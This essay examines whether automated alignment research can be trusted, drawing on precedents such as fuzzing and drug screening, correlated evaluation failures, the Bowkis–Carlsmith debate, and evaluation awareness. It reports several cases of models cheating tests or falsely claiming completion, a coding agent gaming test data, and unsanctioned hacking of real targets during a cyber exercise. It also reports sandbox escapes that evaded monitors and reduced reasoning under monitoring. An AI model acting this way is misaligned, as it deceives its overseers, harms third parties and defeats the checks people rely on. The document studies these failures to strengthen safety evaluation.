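Amdahl's formula describes how much sooner a fixed job can be finished. John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with more computing power tackle larger problems. Google used faster fuzzing to run trillions of inputs a day, rather than to finish Miller's experiments early. Likewise, automatic proof checking saved referees time on ordinary papers, but it also let Thomas Hales's team confirm his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which referees had been unable to check completely. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (Lu, 2026) makes the same objection about computer hardware, where the division of work changes as the machines do.

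The formula can also overestimate the speedup, because automating one part of a project can add work to another. Suppose 80% of a project becomes instant, but the remaining 20% takes 56% longer because people have more to review. The project then speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.2 × 1.56), or about 3.2, instead of 5. Approval times at software companies also rose by 56%, though some of that increase was time spent waiting in a queue.

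A bottleneck can disappear if someone finds another way to do the task. *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post, disputes Jones's forecasts partly because his model assumes a fixed set of tasks. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that assumption but allow new procedures for old tasks, such as tilling soil, which farmers did first by hand, then with an ox and now with a GPS-guided tractor. Proof checking is similar, because Lean can now do what used to take a referee months. Nobody has yet found a comparable procedure for choosing a research problem.

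Some models rule out full automation by assumption. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that AI research always includes some tasks only people can do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists a "lack of taste" among reasons AI might be unable to help with some parts of research. These are reasonable assumptions to explore, but a model that assumes a permanent human bottleneck isn't evidence that one exists.

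Automating the next step sooner can matter more than further gains in the current one. Woodruff reports that Chen and Stratton simulated software output up to 2031. Output rises by 58% if review continues at its current pace, and by 341% if review speeds up as much as coding does. Companies could also speed up review by approving changes that nobody has understood. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports Demirer's more cautious advice to use smaller teams and move people to the later stages.

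### How precedents get chosen

People remember these fields as precedents because something in them was checkable, and often because machines later designed something impressive. Choosing cases this way makes design seem to follow checking more reliably than it does. Suppose a hundred fields had automatic checkers by 2000 and machines went on to do design work in ten of them. Someone who studied only those ten would find that design followed checking every time, but a fair test would include all hundred fields, and design followed checking in only a tenth of those.

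Some automated checks led to little even in the fields in the table. The test generators Randoop and EvoSuite probably contributed little to the programs that now write code, and huge screens against isolated bacterial targets were less productive than much earlier tests in infected animals. Both fields later made progress by other means, so these examples are weaker counterexamples than a field where automated checking never led to design would be.

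The evidence on AI's current abilities has a further bias. Lorica notes that much of METR's evidence about Anthropic involves tasks with clear answers, so it may be of little use for judging messier work. Mistakes can also go unrecorded. The A-Lab's errors became known because a chemist outside the project examined its X-ray patterns, and similar errors elsewhere may still count as successes.

Machines may, however, have made more progress at judgment than these cases show. It is easy to notice when a program starts proving theorems, but an improvement in how it chooses problems could go unnoticed for years, because experts disagree about the right choices and need time to see which ones turn out well.

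## How far the precedents apply to alignment

How useful the precedents are for alignment depends on whether alignment results are more like proofs that Lean has accepted, which mathematicians can rely on, or compounds that have passed an assay, most of which still fail.

Some alignment research is mathematics, and its proofs are as reliable as any others. But a theorem about a way of overseeing AI starts from assumptions about how the AI behaves, and no proof assistant can check whether a trained neural network meets them. Most of the rest is experimental. One transcript of a model behaving badly can show that it is capable of doing so, much like a crash in fuzzing. Finding no bad behavior is more like a compound passing an assay, because a model that behaves well in every Petri scenario may still behave badly in situations those scenarios don't cover.

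Claims that a model is safe rest mostly on tests that found no problems, so drug screening is the closer precedent. But these claims are harder to check than claims that a drug works. Drug companies eventually learn whether a compound works by giving it to a few volunteers and then to more and more patients. AI developers can also release a model gradually, and they find common, mild failures that way. However, a model that behaved well until it had a chance to do something catastrophic would pass every stage of such a trial.

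### Why honest agents could still mislead

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps assess whether the next is safe. The agents and their human colleagues produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new model is not *scheming*, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimated probability is high enough, the developer deploys the model, which then helps assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents aren't trying to sabotage the research, but argue that the assessment could still be badly wrong without anyone noticing.

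Researchers can usually measure progress in a model's capability on a benchmark, but they can't test whether a powerful model is safe by putting it where it could do serious harm and waiting to see what happens. They have to use proxies, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the network or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how far the results carry over. Bowkis and colleagues regard this as a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, and they say the same of combining many such results into one assessment.

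Training agents on human approval teaches them to produce work that looks right to people, so the errors that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Human researchers want approval too, but the paper expects agents' errors to be harder to find, partly because they may not resemble human ones. For example, an agent might name a file scheming_test.py and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents with the same training may also share blind spots, and reviewers with many papers to read will be tempted to hurry.

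Science often recovers from bad judgment. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a medium called the aether, and gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. In alignment, researchers might learn that an assessment was too optimistic only when a deployed model causes a catastrophe.

The paper's evidence is weaker than its reasoning. It cites results on impossible programming tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. But people caught these failures, and the paper's central claim is about failures that people miss, which are hard to count. The A-Lab provides some support from another field, since no one noticed that it had misread X-ray patterns until an outside chemist looked at them.

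### Twenty evaluations with a flaw in common

Suppose a developer runs twenty evaluations, each of which would miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that all twenty miss it is

0.1²⁰ = 10⁻²⁰,

which is effectively zero.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the evaluations share a flaw that makes all of them miss. For example, they might all work only if the model can't recognize a test. The chance that every evaluation misses is then at least 5%, however many the developer adds.

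To compare the two cases fairly, each evaluation on its own should still miss 10% of the time. If q is the chance of a miss when there is no shared flaw, then 0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10, so q is about 0.053. The chance that n evaluations all miss is

0.05 + 0.95 × qⁿ.

| Evaluations | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a 5% chance of a shared flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.26% |
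| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 20 | 10⁻²⁰ | 5.00% |

The second evaluation nearly halves the risk, and the next eighteen together reduce it by about a quarter of a percentage point. Halving the chance of the shared flaw would reduce the total risk to about 2.5%. Similarly, in drug discovery, adding a test that closely matches an earlier one does little good.

The sum also shows how much the developer should conclude from twenty passes. Suppose one in ten models of this kind is dangerous, and safe models always pass. After twenty passes, the chance that this model is dangerous is

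(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) ≈ 0.55%.

A single pass would already have reduced it to 1.1%. A developer who assumed independence would calculate about 10⁻²¹, which is too low by more than 18 orders of magnitude.

The 5% figure is invented, and in practice developers would have to guess it. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all find a model safe but rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If the theory is wrong, the ten papers provide little more evidence than one would. Similarly, if a new model learned to influence its own training, every result that had assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at once.

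Developers already combine evidence in this way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe and pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about is "very unlikely" in its models. It bases this on four narrower arguments, which draw on experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, how Anthropic trained these models, and its alignment assessment. Two of the arguments support a rating of "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on the four being at least partly independent. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognize evaluations more often than Anthropic believes, which could weaken more than one of the four arguments.

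### The case for delegating anyway

Carlsmith traces Leike's plan for an automated alignment researcher to 2022, when Leike called it a minimum viable product for alignment. Carlsmith argues that if people could align superintelligence unaided, they could also build this automated researcher, since aligning the researcher is no harder. The researcher could then do the remaining work much faster. People might also be able to build it even if they couldn't align superintelligence unaided.

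Carlsmith proposes first automating the research that experiments or formal methods can check. The automated researchers would then run a huge number of experiments on ways to evaluate the rest. They might test whether people judge difficult work better after splitting it into smaller questions or hearing two AI systems debate it, and they might learn to read more of what happens inside a network. People would use the best of these methods to supervise AI doing conceptual research, which neither experiments nor proofs can settle. The automated alignment researchers that developed training methods in 2026 are an early example of the experimental part.

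People could evaluate the process that produced a piece of work as well as the work itself, much as a student trusts a physics textbook partly because professors wrote it. For AI, this means studying how a system's behavior on work people can check carries over to work they can't. Carlsmith admits this is harder with AI than with human colleagues, whom people can often trust to be trying to do good research.

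He responds to the worry about flawed human judgment by arguing that other fields face it too. Companies want AI to do biology and plan business strategy, so they have strong reasons to pay for better ways of evaluating fuzzy work. People have also judged experimental science fairly well so far, and he thinks much of alignment research is similar. But he accepts that solutions from other fields could come too late, and that mistakes in alignment may do more harm.

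Bowkis and colleagues reply that good performance on easily supervised tasks may not carry over to the hard ones. To check, researchers would need either a way to evaluate the hard tasks, which is the original problem, or a much better theory of how training generalizes. Splitting up a task helps only if people judge the pieces better than the whole. The pieces of a safety assessment are also uncertain and correlated, and no existing method combines them well. In a debate, for example, two AI systems can narrow a logical argument to one disputed step, but a safety assessment may depend on how dozens of experiments bear on one another.

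Some feedback does arrive safely, so the worry about feedback also has a partial answer. After incidents with a new model inside the company, OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment and built evaluations from the failures. Improving the model's performance on those evaluations then led to safer behavior in production. This helps with failures that people can see and survive, but it helps little with a model that hides its first serious failure until nobody can undo it.

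The two sides differ mainly in how confident they are that progress on checkable research will make the rest checkable. Carlsmith concedes that a safety case is partly conceptual, since somebody has to combine the evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues don't propose giving up on automation, and automated researchers could help run several of the experiments they recommend. One experiment would give agents the records of research projects completed after the agents' training data ends, then check whether they can continue the work and reach the known results.

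The other fields support each view to some extent. Models that wrote their proofs in prose won gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which suggests that a skill can spread to work a machine can't mark. But graders can readily agree on whether an Olympiad proof is right. In software, an agent's success at passing tests had almost no statistical association with whether it followed a project's design rules. Judging a safety assessment is more like judging whether code follows those rules than like grading an Olympiad proof, which favors Bowkis and colleagues.

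### Models that recognize a test

A language model can detect signs that a situation is staged and behave differently because of them. None of the earlier cases has this problem. A compound can't detect whether it is in an assay or a patient, and a proof stays the same whoever checks it.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests of models before their release. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in one of these tests Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an evaluation. That doesn't establish that the model behaved differently as a result, and the evidence on this is mixed.

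Some of the evidence suggests that models look safer than they are when they recognize a test. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed features inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that are linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being in a test less often and misbehaved more. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a November experiment that put Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in a scenario where it could cheat. Adding one line that described the scenario as a benchmark cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single artificial scenario, and peralice calls it tentative.

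In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, by contrast, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in safety evaluations with comparable decisions in real use and found that all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. The gap was also largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. A model may therefore do badly because it misunderstands a test's purpose, which makes its score a poor guide to real use even when the score understates how safe the model is.

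Anthropic measures whether models recognize tests in its own audits, but cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company barely estimates how this recognition affects behavior. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, readings from inside the model linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The figure doesn't show whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would have made without that awareness.

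A model can also mistake real life for a test. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network but left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so belief in a simulation can't fully explain the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behavior as evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

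Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models recognizing the test. Drug researchers have no equivalent dispute, because a compound can't recognize that it is being tested.

Researchers often detect recognition by reading what a model writes while it reasons, and this is becoming less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. According to 凤凰网's description of the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, without writing down any working, solve problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could only solve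 those that would take about 6 minutes. OpenAI also found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored.

Some models are also getting better at avoiding monitors that see only their actions. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs.

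### Practices worth borrowing

Drug companies greatly increased the number of compounds they screened but could only guess at an assay's predictive validity. Alignment teams could make the same mistake with evaluation scenarios. They should measure how well their evaluations predict models' behavior in use, as Hsu and Arnesen began to do. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* offers another method, which replays recent real conversations, with identifying details removed, using the new model before its release.

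The correlation between test scores and real behavior would be hard to measure across models because there are so few models. Anthropic's first run of Petri covered 14. If the measured correlation across those 14 were 0.5, the true value could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.8. Developers would learn more by comparing many kinds of behavior within each model.

They would also have to let other people see the data. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that even indirect measures of whether a model recognizes a test need checking against its behavior in deployment, and OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get such data because users' conversations are private. One solution is for outside evaluators to work within the company. None of this can directly measure how well a test predicts a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so how well it predicts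 ordinary failures is also only a proxy.

The patching backlog is a good reason to fund triage before trying to produce more findings. GitHub's small pilot, which checked each flaw before contacting anyone, got a much larger share fixed than Project Glasswing did. An alignment team should likewise hire and train reviewers before it adds many more automated researchers, and let the agents produce findings only as fast as reviewers can assess them.

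Bowkis and colleagues suggest a way to reduce how much reviewers have to read. An agent would periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to capture its findings, and a separate agent would try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. More accurate predictions would indicate a better summary. This seems safer than asking an agent to pick the most important papers, which leaves reviewers dependent on its choice. But if the original studies share a false assumption, a faithful summary will contain it too.

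Hidden tests worked well in CASP, the protein-prediction contest. In *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, Lorica (2026) retells a software example of what happens without them. A coding agent made a simple database about six times faster, and it passed the tests. The agent had noticed a pattern in the test data, so its program calculated the expected answers instead of storing anything, which a few unpredictable values in the tests would have exposed.

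A hidden test also becomes less reliable with use, because every score reveals some information about the test, as the April weak-to-strong study showed. Developers should therefore limit the number of attempts as well as hide the questions. Hiding the questions stops an agent from tuning its work to the test, but a model can still recognize that it is being tested, even if it has never seen the questions. Hidden tests for alignment therefore also need to look like ordinary work, and records of real use are the obvious source.

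For each decision, developers should also record who chose the measure, who set the pass mark and what result would have changed the decision. People chose the A-Lab's low standard of purity, and in the August study of ten alignment failures, people set the limit on how much a method could reduce general ability. These records would matter even more once agents write the metrics that other agents try to score well on, because a flaw in such a metric would affect all the research that used it.

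Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposes four claims that could form the basis of such a record. A developer should be able to state confidently that training didn't reward the model for subverting its developers, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that the model never tried it during internal use, and that its reasoning would have revealed any attempt. Apollo wants outside evaluators with lasting, deep access to the company to verify these claims. Anthropic's August risk report includes Claude's review of the company's own assessment. Claude may well find errors that people miss, but the record should state that it belongs to the same model family as the systems under review.
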